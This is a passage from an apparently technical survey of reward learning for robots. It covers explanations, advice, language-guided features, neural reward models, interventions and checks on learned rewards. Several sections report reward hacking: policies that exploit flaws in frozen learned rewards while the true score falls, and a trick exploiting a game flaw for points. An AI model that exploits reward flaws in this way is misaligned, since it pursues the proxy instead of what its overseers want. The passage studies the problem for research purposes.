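Suppose the cup's owner prefers the detour to the straight path and names the laptop as the reason. Under "be quick and avoid the laptop", the laptop accounts for 1.5 of the difference in reward and time for 0.5. With β = 2, the owner would name the laptop 88 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent under "be quick". The probabilities of choosing the detour are also 88 and 27 per cent. Together, the choice and the reason raise the probability of "be quick and avoid the laptop" from 0.5 to 0.91, as much as rejecting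 the straight path twice without giving a reason.

Ten people taught a simulated car their preferred driving style, answering 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 with the extra question. In new situations, they chose the behaviour learned with the extra question 74 per cent of the time. That method had twice as many answers to learn from, so the result shows that answering the extra question is useful, but not that it is a better use of time than answering another comparison. People seemed willing to answer the extra question, rating its usefulness 5.8 out of 7 on average.

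In simulations, when people named features at random, the robot learned about as well as it did from comparisons alone. Letting people say "I don't know" helped, but choosing questions with that answer in mind made learning much worse, and Basu and colleagues could not fully explain why. They did not test people who consistently give the wrong reason, such as an owner who always blames the arm's speed when the problem is its route.

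Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from what the person leaves out. If the owner mentions only the laptop, the system assumes brightness and every other unmentioned feature did not affect the choice. It then swaps the values of those features between the two options and adds the result as a new comparison with the same answer. With five unmentioned features, one real answer can produce 31 extra comparisons.

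In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, and a user study found no significant increase in effort. These tasks involve single choices rather than sequences of movements.

The extra comparisons can be wrong when people mention only their main reason. Suppose three features favour the detour, by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the owner mentions only the first. Swapping the values of the other two between the paths changes the total difference from 1.8 to −0.2. The owner would now prefer the other path, but the system records a preference for the detour. The question should therefore cover every feature that mattered, although answering it takes longer than naming only the most important one.

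### Teaching a feature the robot lacks

A person can't choose the right feature if it isn't on the list. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues let people teach the robot the missing feature separately, before it learns how much that feature matters.

The robot can detect that it is missing a feature when a person pushes it to correct its motion. After a push, it calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something the robot doesn't measure. The robot then asks the person to teach it the missing feature, instead of attributing the push to the wrong features.

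The lesson consists of feature traces, which are movements along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. In the protocol from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a trace for keeping a cup upright starts with the cup upside down and ends with it upright.

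A neural network learns the feature by being trained to score each state in a trace higher than every later one. The average trace in the experiments had 31 states, which gives 465 ordered pairs. The network is also trained to give all the starting points the same high score and all the end points the same low score. For most features, the person doesn't have to provide any numbers. If a trace has to start or end where the feature is only partly present, the person gives its level there as a percentage.

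Four traces by an expert were enough to teach height above the table or distance from the laptop. A more complicated feature, which penalized passing between two objects, needed more traces. The arm's state included 27 position values and the rotation of its hand, and accidental correlations made it hard to learn from positions and rotation together. Bobu and colleagues therefore used only one or the other for each feature, which means they supplied some of the information about what was relevant.

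They then compared rewards built on the taught features with rewards that maximum-entropy IRL learned directly from the state. When an expert taught one missing feature, the resulting reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data they tried.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught features, using a mouse and a simulated arm because of the pandemic. A single feature taught by these novices still led to a better reward than IRL did, even though IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But a reward built entirely from novice-taught features was not reliably better than IRL's. The errors in several features added up, and later demonstrations could change the features' weights but not correct the features.

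The participants also knew in advance which feature to teach. An owner who just feels uneasy about the arm may not know where a trace should start.

### Advice for part of the state space

Some knowledge applies only in certain situations, such as the rule "turn right at a red light if the road is clear." *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice* (Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues, 2013) adds such rules to IRL. An adviser picks some states and lists actions to prefer and actions to avoid in them, or says that one group of states is better than another.

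They start from Ng and Russell's linear program and add a condition for each piece of advice. For advice about actions, the condition is

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ≥ ζ + δ

where a is a preferred action and a′ an avoidable one. The adviser can set a minimum margin δ, and the solver tries to make the extra margin ζ as large as possible. It balances this against fitting the demonstrations and keeping most rewards at zero. A negative δ lets strong evidence from the demonstrations override the advice.

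In one test on a grid of 100 squares, the demonstrator moved completely at random. Standard IRL learned a reward of zero everywhere, while nine pieces of advice produced a reward that led towards the goal. On a smaller grid with four pits, robots without advice never reached the goal more than half the time. Robots behaved nearly optimally when given either advice about eight states or two statements about which groups of states were better.

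The count of two is slightly misleading, since one statement can cover hundreds of states. But this breadth also makes advice attractive to an owner, who can say "anywhere above the laptop is worse than anywhere above bare table" without demonstrating a path.

Advice helped most in states the demonstrator never visited, so it is a good way to supplement demonstrations in which the laptop was always out of the way.

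When Kunapuli and colleagues removed a tenth of the states from the advice, the robot could recover much of the missing information from good demonstrations. Replacing a tenth of the states with incorrect ones did more damage. All the tests were run in simulation with advice that suited the task, so they don't show how often real advisers make mistakes.

### Reasons in ordinary language

The methods so far, apart from feature traces, need features or states that a person can identify individually. A robot that works from camera images may have neither. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) attach a short sentence, such as "the cube is larger", to each comparison. Their system ReCouPLe uses the sentence to select the part of its own description of the runs that should explain the choice.

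A neural network turns each run into a list of numbers, φ. A language model turns the task description and the reason into lists of the same length, θ and ψ. The reward is φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ ÷ ψ · ψ) × ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Training pushes the reward from φ_reason to predict the person's choice by itself. The stricter of two versions also pushes the reward from φ_rest to be equal for both runs. If ψ were (1, 0), for example, the reward from the first number in φ would have to predict the choice and, in the stricter version, the reward from the second would have to be the same for both runs.

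The test was a trap. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training data for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. For picking up a cube it was red, and for placing one it was blue. Every method predicted the training preferences almost perfectly. The researchers then swapped the colours:

| Accuracy after swapping colours | Picking up | Placing |
|---|---|---|
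| Comparisons, one task at a time | 54% | 83% |
| Comparisons, both tasks together | 60% | 82% |
| Comparisons with reasons added as a separate score | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82% | 94% |

Reasons helped only when the training also stopped other features from explaining the choice. With camera images, the reward learned from picking alone was right 17 per cent of the time after the swap, much worse than guessing, because it depended on the colour. ReCouPLe reached 71 per cent when trained on two tasks and 96 per cent when trained on four. For pulling a cube without camera images, training on all four tasks without reasons worked slightly better than ReCouPLe.

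People would not need to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy on picking was still 78 per cent. But a program wrote all the reasons, and in the cube test they were always correct. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy. A wrong reason could do more harm than no reason, because training would suppress the feature that mattered.

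### Letting a language model choose the features

A person can also give an instruction with a demonstration. Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues (a different Hwang), gives a language model the instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a description of the state. The model labels each of the state's 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. These labels can change with each instruction, and the person never sees them.

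The simplest way to use this mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. Masked IRL instead changes each one at random during training and penalizes the reward function if its output changes:

total error = IRL error + λ × the sum, over irrelevant numbers, of |R(changed state) − R(state)|

The difference matters when the mask is wrong, because setting a number to zero removes it permanently, while strong evidence from the demonstrations that the number matters can outweigh a penalty. With perfect masks, both approaches beat a method that used the language only as an extra input. With the language model's masks, zeroing performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty still worked well.

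After training on many preferences, a reward model without masks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations of each new preference to perform as well as one with masks. For the tests on a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences, so a robot's owner would depend on someone else having recorded most of the demonstrations.

For clear instructions about one object, the language model never left out a relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. For vague instructions such as "Stay away", almost half of those it kept were irrelevant. Showing the model how the demonstration differed from the shortest path helped it identify what the person meant, which it did 76 per cent of the time. The share of irrelevant numbers fell to 30 per cent, but the model left out relevant numbers slightly more often.

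Masked IRL can only choose among features the robot already has. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that can also write new ones. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a program that measures distance to the laptop, extends it to other electronics and removes a feature about a bowl. FLEX then learns the features' weights from demonstrations. This split makes sense because people can name a laptop more easily than they can say how many seconds of delay protecting it is worth.

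Adding features is not always enough. In simple navigation tests, a system that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when one was missing, but 0.59 when it needed to broaden an existing one. However, the extra operations can introduce errors. If the owner doesn't mind coffee near a calculator, the arm will take needless detours. A correction about the laptop could lead the model to remove a feature that the owner still cares about but didn't mention. Showing the owner the edited list before using it would catch many of these errors.

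### Highlight, explain or vary the demonstrations?

The methods differ in who decides what is relevant and how long that decision lasts.

| Method | Who decides what matters | Where the decision applies |
|---|---|---|
| Selection from demonstrations | Software, from the person's actions | The whole task |
| Highlighting | The supervisor, on a screen | One judgement |
| Questions about features | The person, from a list | One comparison, although the answer may change a lasting weight |
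| Feature traces | The person, by moving the robot | Every later situation |
| Advice | The person, for chosen states | Those states |
| Reasons for comparisons | The person, in a sentence | One comparison |
| Masks from instructions | A language model | One instruction |
| Edits from corrections | A language model | Until a later correction changes them |

None of these studies compares highlighting, explaining and extra demonstrations with the same people on the same task, so the choice depends mostly on practical considerations.

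Varying the demonstrations is the best first step when the scene is easy to rearrange. A single demonstration with the lamp off and the laptop in the way separates the two features, which a hundred identical demonstrations could not do. The owner doesn't need to know which features are accidental, because moving the furniture, changing the lighting and standing somewhere else between demonstrations makes the irrelevant features vary more nearly at random. Each new example then removes about half of the accidental matches. Advice is a better choice when demonstrations are tiring, or when the important situation is rare or dangerous, because the person can describe a situation without putting the robot in it.

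Highlighting works well when the relevant features change from one judgement to the next and the supervisor can point to them on a screen. The robot must also be slow enough, as the Plymouth supervisor found. Explanations suit recorded runs and features that are easy to name but hard to find in a list of numbers. In the cube test, a quarter of the reasons gave most of the benefit, so a robot could ask "why?" only when several features would explain the answer equally well, and accept "I don't know".

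If the robot doesn't measure the relevant feature, someone has to teach it the feature with traces or write a program that computes the feature. If the robot's sensors can't detect the feature, it needs another sensor. For example, a robot whose state lists only animals and events can't detect a child's boredom.

In every case, keeping a doubtful feature is safer than deleting it. Five unnecessary yes/no features that vary at random leave an average of 0.3 accidental matches after four examples, and two more examples reduce that to 0.08. But if the robot has deleted the laptop from its state, no number of examples will teach it to go around the laptop.

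## Learning neural reward models from images and larger tasks

A robot that sees the table only through a camera has no list of features, such as the laptop or the lamp, to keep or delete. Its state is an image, so a neural network has to compute the reward from the pixels. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained such networks for video games. Each network took four small greyscale frames as input, a total of 28,224 numbers.

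Learning a reward model from images takes far more human data, because the network has to learn what a laptop looks like as well as how much it matters. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person answering comparisons provides only a few hundred bits of information an hour. They used up to 6,800 comparisons per game, about nine hours' work at the rate they assume, while DemPref's users answered 15.

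The robot also can no longer store its exact belief about the reward. When the only candidates were "be quick" and "be quick and avoid the laptop", it could store a probability for each. A network with 100,000 adjustable weights can represent too many reward functions to list this way. Even a Gaussian (bell-shaped) approximation needs a table with 10 billion entries, one for every pair of weights.

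The worst problem is that a policy trained on the network's rewards will favor behavior that the network scores too highly. Suppose the arm can choose between the detour, which truly scores −1, and 1,000 bad runs that all truly score −2. The network scores the detour correctly, but its errors on the bad runs are random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 23 of the bad runs will then score higher than the detour, and the highest will score about −0.4. A robot that picks the highest score will choose that run, and searching more bad runs tends to turn up even larger errors.

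### Imitation first, comparisons after

Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play nine Atari games without access to the score:

1. An expert plays the game a few times, and the policy learns to copy the expert's actions.
2. The policy plays, and a person compares pairs of clips from its games, each 1.7 seconds long.
3. The reward network learns to predict the person's choices using the Boltzmann model, on the assumption that one answer in ten is random.
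4. The policy trains on the network's rewards for 100,000 steps, while still learning from the demonstrations. The program then picks new clips and returns to step 2.

The loop runs 500 times. Demonstrations train the policy directly, and comparisons train the reward. In one version, the demonstrations also train the reward. The program pairs each early clip with a random clip of the expert and automatically marks the expert's as preferred, so 500 human answers are supplemented by 1,000 automatic ones.

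In most of the experiments, a program with access to the game score answered the comparisons. With about 1,000 answers, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, comparisons alone produced no progress because the policy hardly ever did anything worth preferring. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement in the games that needed them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

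Demonstrations did harm when the expert was weak. In the racing game Enduro, the trained programs beat the expert under every condition, and learning from the demonstrations lowered their scores. In Breakout, automatically preferring the expert's clips hurt performance because the expert never used the best tactic, getting the ball behind the wall.

### Loopholes in a frozen reward

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward networks from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new policies on them from scratch. The new policies never did significantly better than the original ones, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. These policies exploited flaws in the learned reward, so the predicted reward rose while the true score fell sharply.

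During the original training, the person compared clips of such behaviour soon after the policy adopted it, and the answers corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. The person had judged less than 1 per cent of the policy's steps, but those steps came from its recent behaviour.

A neural reward may be reliable only near the behaviour that people have already judged, and a new policy, or the same robot in a rearranged room, can quickly leave that region. This seriously limits the argument that a reward function is the most transferable description of a task.

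Answers from real people gave similar results to the program's answers in most games, but worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the person cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball and collect an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person penalized deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the answers were also mistakes, but these mattered little in most games.

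Comparisons also conveyed little about how much better one clip was than another. A clip worth 100 points and a clip worth 11 both simply beat a clip worth 10. A judge who makes occasional mistakes reveals something about the size of the difference, because they rarely get an easy choice wrong, but a perfectly consistent judge reveals only the order. Partly for this reason, the policy never learned to surface in Seaquest, where a submarine has to come up for air. It scored about 500, while a similar learner with access to the true score reached 12,400.

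### Ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which needs no human input while the policy trains. Someone ranks a set of demonstrations in advance, and the reward network learns from each pair as a comparison, using the Boltzmann model.

Suppose that a robot spends 4, 3 and 2 seconds above the laptop in three demonstrations, and the owner ranks them from worst to best in that order. A robot that matched their average would spend three seconds there. But a reward that fits the ranking must fall as time above the laptop rises, so a robot that maximizes it may avoid the laptop altogether and do better than any of the demonstrations. This is a guess about runs that nobody has ranked, since a reward that levels off below two seconds would fit the ranking just as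 well.

T-REX gets enough data to train a network by comparing short stretches of the demonstrations instead of whole runs. Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, but in most games they yielded 6,000 pairs of stretches. Some of the resulting labels are wrong, because a good run can contain a bad stretch.

The demonstrations came from different stages of a program's training. In seven of eight Atari games, the policy that T-REX trained beat the best demonstration, and in four it more than doubled the score. In Breakout it scored 221 against the best demonstration's 32. In Hero, the exception, it scored 0 against 13,235. The gain in Q*bert, from 800 to about 32,000, looks more like luck than extrapolation. The learned reward was poor at predicting the true scores of play that surpassed the demonstrations, but the policy happened to find a repeatable trick that none of them had used.

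The rankings don't have to be very accurate. When online workers compared the demonstrations, the majority answer was right for 63 to 88 per cent of the pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

D-REX is the version that makes its own rankings by adding noise to a copied policy. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* also gives a condition under which a robot is certain to beat its teacher:

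teacher's shortfall > feature gap + 2 × largest reward error ÷ (1 − γ)

The shortfall is how much less reward the teacher earns than the best policy. The feature gap is the largest difference in any feature expectation between the robot's policy and the best one, and the reward error is the largest error in any state. If that error is at most 0.02, the last term is 0.4 when γ = 0.9 and 4 when γ = 0.99, and the teacher must fall short by more than that amount. Bad teachers are therefore easier to beat, and small errors matter more when the robot gives more weight to future rewards.

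D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including two with simulated running robots. In Q*bert, the policy beat it by exploiting a known flaw in the game that gives almost unlimited points. The published scores for both T-REX and D-REX are the best of three training runs as measured by the true reward, which a robot's owner would not have.

Both methods finish learning the reward before they train the policy, and Ibarz and colleagues found loopholes in rewards learned this way. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises the related objection that the policy can reach states that are not in the demonstrations. It also questions whether more noise always means worse performance in complex tasks, which D-REX has to assume.

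### Combining demonstrations and comparisons in one network

A network can learn its reward from demonstrations and comparisons at the same time, but the two can conflict. Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences (AILP), which Taranovic and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains one reward network both to tell demonstrations from the robot's behaviour and to predict a person's comparisons. If the demonstrations pass over the laptop and the owner prefers a run that avoids it, training on the demonstrations lowers that run's reward because it looks unlike a demonstration, while training on the comparison raises it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such interference makes training unstable.

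Their own method, SPW, uses demonstrations to work out which steps a comparison was about. A comparison constrains only the total reward of a run, so a network can spread the reward almost evenly over the steps and still predict every answer. SPW finds the distance dₜ from each step to the most similar demonstrated step, and multiplies the step's reward by a weight:

wₜ = exp(−dₜ ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of exp(−d ÷ τ) over all steps in the run

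A small τ concentrates the weight on the steps most like the demonstration. With one demonstration and 100 comparisons, SPW had the highest average success rate in six of eight simulated manipulation tasks. Its success rate at closing a box was 47 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the next best method. The other methods in that test used only comparisons, so SPW had extra information from the demonstration.

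The weights may be smallest on the steps an owner objects to. Suppose the demonstration goes around the laptop, and the owner rejects a five-step run because two of its steps pass over the laptop. Those two steps are at a distance of 1 from the demonstration and the other three at 0.1. With τ = 0.5, each step over the laptop gets a weight of 5 per cent and each harmless step 30 per cent, so the rejection counts mostly against the harmless steps.

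### LEOPARD

LEOPARD, from *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025; a different Brown), turns every input into a ranking, so it doesn't need separate imitation and comparison losses. It ranks good demonstrations above everything the robot has done and failed demonstrations below it. If the person has ranked the demonstrations within either group, LEOPARD uses that order too. Each comparison is a separate ranking of two short stretches of behavior.

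LEOPARD treats each run τ in a ranking as a choice of that run over everything below it:

P(τ) = exp(β × R(τ)) ÷ (exp(β × R(τ)) + the sum of exp(β × R(τ′)) over all runs τ′ below τ)

loss = −the sum of log P(τ) over all runs and rankings + a smoothness penalty

The penalty discourages sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, which makes the reward easier for a policy to learn from. Unlike the reward-rational choice model, LEOPARD needs only recorded runs.

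For example, training might compare three trajectories: a demonstration of the ten-second detour, a robot run along the straight path, and a failed five-second demonstration with four seconds above the laptop. Under "be quick and avoid the laptop", these score −1, −2 and −3.5. With β = 1, the demonstration has a probability of 0.69 of ranking first among the three, and the robot's run has a probability of 0.82 of ranking above the failed demonstration. The loss without the penalty is therefore −log 0.69 − log 0.82 = 0.57. Under "be quick", the scores are −1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the loss is 2.15. Training will therefore favour "be quick and avoid the laptop".

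Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that when the loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the reward puts every pair in the right order, as it does here. This guarantee won't help much with real data, because the loss sums over all the comparisons. If the network gives the correct order a probability of 0.9 in each of 200 comparisons, the loss is about 21.

LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above both the robot's past and future behaviour. This becomes a practical problem if the arm finds a better detour than its teacher's, because the loss still trains the reward model to score the arm's run below the demonstration. The opposite problem arose in one test task, where the robot's early runs could be as bad as the failed demonstrations, so the researchers changed the ranking for that task.

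Training cycles eight times through collecting comparisons, fitting the reward and training the policy. Human input affects the policy only through the reward. The researchers compared LEOPARD with AILP and with the usual two-stage approach, in which a network learns from demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL and then from comparisons. They tested four simulated tasks, with 16 training runs for each setting. The table gives the average final reward. For AILP and the two-stage approach, it gives the result from the best of several settings in each task.

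| Method and human input | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations and comparisons | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| AILP, same input | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| IRL, then comparisons, same input | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
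| LEOPARD, good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

LEOPARD clearly outperformed the other two methods when all three learned from demonstrations and comparisons. When they learned only from good demonstrations, LEOPARD was well ahead on Half Cheetah and Ant, but on Cliff Walking it averaged 580 to IRL's 849.

The case for mixing inputs is weaker. Adding comparisons to good demonstrations gave the best result only on Half Cheetah, and chance could explain that difference. Brown, Ek and Mullins write that using all three inputs worked best on Cliff Walking, but in their final scores the combination of good and failed demonstrations did better. Results on Half Cheetah and Ant were much worse when failed demonstrations were included. This may be because each mixture contained less of each input, leaving the robot fewer good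 demonstrations to learn from. Good demonstrations with comparisons seem to be a reliable default, since they did reasonably well on every task, while comparisons alone failed on Cliff Walking.

All the feedback was simulated, under favourable conditions. Trained programs gave the demonstrations, which were ranked by their true reward. Another program answered the comparisons using the Boltzmann model that LEOPARD assumes, so LEOPARD had the right model of its teacher. The researchers also set the amount of feedback to what LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. They left out AILP's own methods of exploring and choosing questions, and removed extremely bad runs from the Cliff Walking results, including two of LEOPARD's 16 runs with demonstrations and comparisons. These choices probably don't explain the whole gap, but the experiments don't show how LEOPARD would cope with an owner who ranks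 things carelessly.

### Choosing questions for a network

LEOPARD picks its comparisons mostly at random. Ibarz and colleagues tried asking about the runs on which several networks disagreed, but this slowed training and worked no better than asking about random runs. Mehta and Losey later chose their questions by disagreement too.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead keeps an approximate belief over the weights of a single network. The method trains the network on some early comparisons and finds the few directions in which its weights moved most during training. The belief then covers only positions along those directions. With 100 directions, its covariance matrix has 10,000 entries instead of 10 billion. An extended Kalman filter, a standard robotics tool for tracking something through noisy measurements, updates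 the belief after each answer. To choose the next question, the program samples networks from the belief and uses them to calculate the information gain, as DemPref does with feature weights.

This method, PreferenceEKF, needed no more comparisons than four alternatives and ran much faster. Its confidence also matched its accuracy at least as well as theirs did. Policies trained on its rewards performed about as well as those trained on the alternatives' rewards, but that is weak evidence. One of the two benchmarks was D4RL, which Gao and colleagues avoided because policies can do well on it even with incorrect rewards.

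The belief also can't represent anything outside the chosen directions. If the early comparisons never involved a laptop, there may be no direction for how much the person cares about one, and in that case the robot won't ask about it.

### General reward models for robots

Training a new reward network for every task is too much work for most robot owners. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a general one that takes a video of a run and the instruction as input and scores the run from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

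Most of the researchers' videos showed successful demonstrations, which can't teach a network to recognize failure, so they turned some successes into failures. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is changed to "clean the pot", and a video cut short becomes an example of partial progress. They also used videos of actual successes and failures, which people had scored for progress. The full training set had 45,072 examples. Leaving out the artificial failures raised the average error of the smaller of their two models from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

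The larger model was off by 0.67 points on 2,831 examples that people had checked, slightly better than the best of the general-purpose models from late 2025 (0.69). In the researchers' simulations, more accurate reward models led to better policies (r = 0.83).

They then used the model to improve a real arm's policy, which had first learned from demonstrations. The success rates come from 20 trials of each task:

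| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| A person's yes/no judgement of each run | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gap between RoboReward and the person was small enough that it could be due to chance, although 20 trials are too few to rule out a real difference. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per run, so the person had to give at least 86 yes/no answers per task. An owner could do that in an afternoon.

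RoboReward would not penalize a robot arm for carrying coffee over the laptop, because its scale describes only the final state. If the arm then puts the coffee down in the right place, it has met every requirement of "bring me the coffee". A general model can supply the part of the reward that is common to all owners, which is what counts as finishing the task, but the owner still has to supply the rest. *Robometer* (2026) also builds a general reward model for robots, using comparisons between trajectories to do so at scale.

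### Taking over while the robot learns

Much recent work on real robot arms relies on interventions, in which a person takes control when the arm goes wrong and hands it back afterwards. *Res-HIL* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, the usual point of comparison, as combining demonstrations, interventions and reinforcement learning to train a policy from camera images on the robot itself. The policy learns directly from the person's actions, but the reward comes from a separate classifier that people train beforehand to recognize success in images.

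An intervention therefore changes the policy but not the reward. If the owner steers the cup around the laptop, the policy learns a detour that works. But the classifier gives the same reward for either route, and discounting favours the faster one. With γ = 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 is worth 0.59 after the five-second straight path and 0.35 after the ten-second detour. Once the owner stops intervening, further training could lead the arm back over the laptop.

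*Res-HIL* uses the timing of a person's intervention to adjust the reward, and the person's actions to train a small correction to a policy that the robot learned earlier by imitation.

Interventions raise the same credit-assignment question as TAMER's key presses. A successful run with a takeover contains both the robot's mistake and the person's rescue. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticizes existing methods for learning from every step of such a run in the same way. *ReF-HIL* (2026) makes a correction for up to ten of the robot's steps just before each takeover. *GAINS* (2026) points out that real interventions are often late, inconsistent or noisy, although earlier methods assume they are reliable.

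Human interventions are also a lot of work. In the five real tasks of *UniIntervene* (2026), HIL-SERL succeeded 81 per cent of the time with a human intervention rate of 34 per cent. Letting software intervene as well raised success to 88 per cent and cut the human rate to 15 per cent. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the person's interventions with automatic ones based on a single demonstration. On five of six tasks, it reached perfect success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL, which started with 20 demonstrations. Such automatic guidance keeps the robot close to the demonstration, so it can't replace an owner who objects to a mistake in the demonstration.

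The success classifier can fail too. *EvoHIL* (2026) reports that fixed visual reward models fail when the scene changes, so it adapts its reward model during training. In six tasks under changed lighting, its rewards matched people's confirmations of success better than the rewards from the comparison methods did.

Researchers now use interventions to improve robot foundation models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into actions. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two such methods. ConRFT combines behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning, and HAPO uses interventions to steer the model away from unwanted movements. Both still must learn the entire task by reinforcement learning. ConRFT also keeps imitating during reinforcement learning, which makes it depend more on demonstration quality, according to *GAINS*. The toy monkey test shows how much success labels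 alone can improve a policy that has already learned from demonstrations.

The systems differ most in where they send the person's input:

| System | Human input that trains the reward | Human input that trains the policy directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Comparisons and, in one version, demonstrations | Demonstrations |
| T-REX | Ranked demonstrations | None |
| D-REX | Demonstrations, which software ranks after adding noise | None |
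| LEOPARD | Demonstrations, rankings and comparisons | None |
| RoboReward | Demonstrations and progress scores from many robots | Demonstrations, before reinforcement learning |
| HIL-SERL | Images of success and failure | Demonstrations and interventions |
| *Res-HIL* | The timing of interventions | Demonstrations and the actions taken in interventions |

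## Checking the learned reward and finding its faults

A robot can fail even when it is trained with a reward model that predicts nearly all of a person's choices. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues trained reward networks for three simulated tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, then tested them on 1,770 new comparisons. A program that had access to the true reward labeled all the comparisons.

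| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards rather than in policy training. Judging a learned reward requires several tests, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort.

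### Score runs in changed scenes

One way to check a learned reward is to see whether it correctly ranks recorded or simulated runs, including a few bad ones, from a scene that differs from training. For the cup, some runs would have the laptop in the way and others would have it at the other end of the table, with the lamp on and off. This takes minutes because the robot doesn't have to move.

Test scenes are most revealing when they remove the option that the robot would normally choose. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and a robot that has learned the order A, C, B. The robot correctly goes to A when it can, but if A is blocked, it goes to C, the person's least preferred option.

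Changing how reliably the robot moves can also expose an error. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions that produce the same path on a small grid when every move succeeds. If the robot can slip, one of them makes it accept a small penalty to stay away from a cliff, and the other does not. Scoring the robot's runs in changed scenes will still miss errors that appear only under changes nobody thought to test.

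### Ask people to compare new runs

To test a reward model, researchers can show people pairs of runs that were not used to train it and count how often its ranking matches theirs. If the pairs are chosen at random and the rankings match on 60 in a row, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the model's ranking differs from people's on fewer than 5 per cent of such pairs.

A reward model's accuracy on test pairs applies only to similar pairs. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a robot maximizing the reward will move away from the behaviour in the test set, so the pairs should include runs from the robot's latest policy. Accuracy is also a poor way to choose between models. In one experiment by Tien and colleagues, models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5 per cent accuracy that had learned from less data.

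### Train a new policy from scratch

A good way to check a learned reward is to freeze it, train a new policy on it in simulation, and watch what the policy does. Checking the policy that learned alongside the reward is not enough, because that policy can perform well even when new policies trained on the same reward do badly. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial IRL in a simulated maze, where a policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. The policies that had learned alongside the rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

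If the new policy behaves badly, its learned reward can be compared with that of a run known to be good. The reward is wrong if the bad behaviour scores higher, but if the good run does, training failed to find that behaviour. Tien and colleagues saw such a training failure with a simulated half-cheetah, where the expert policy scored 816 under the learned reward and the new policy scored 191.

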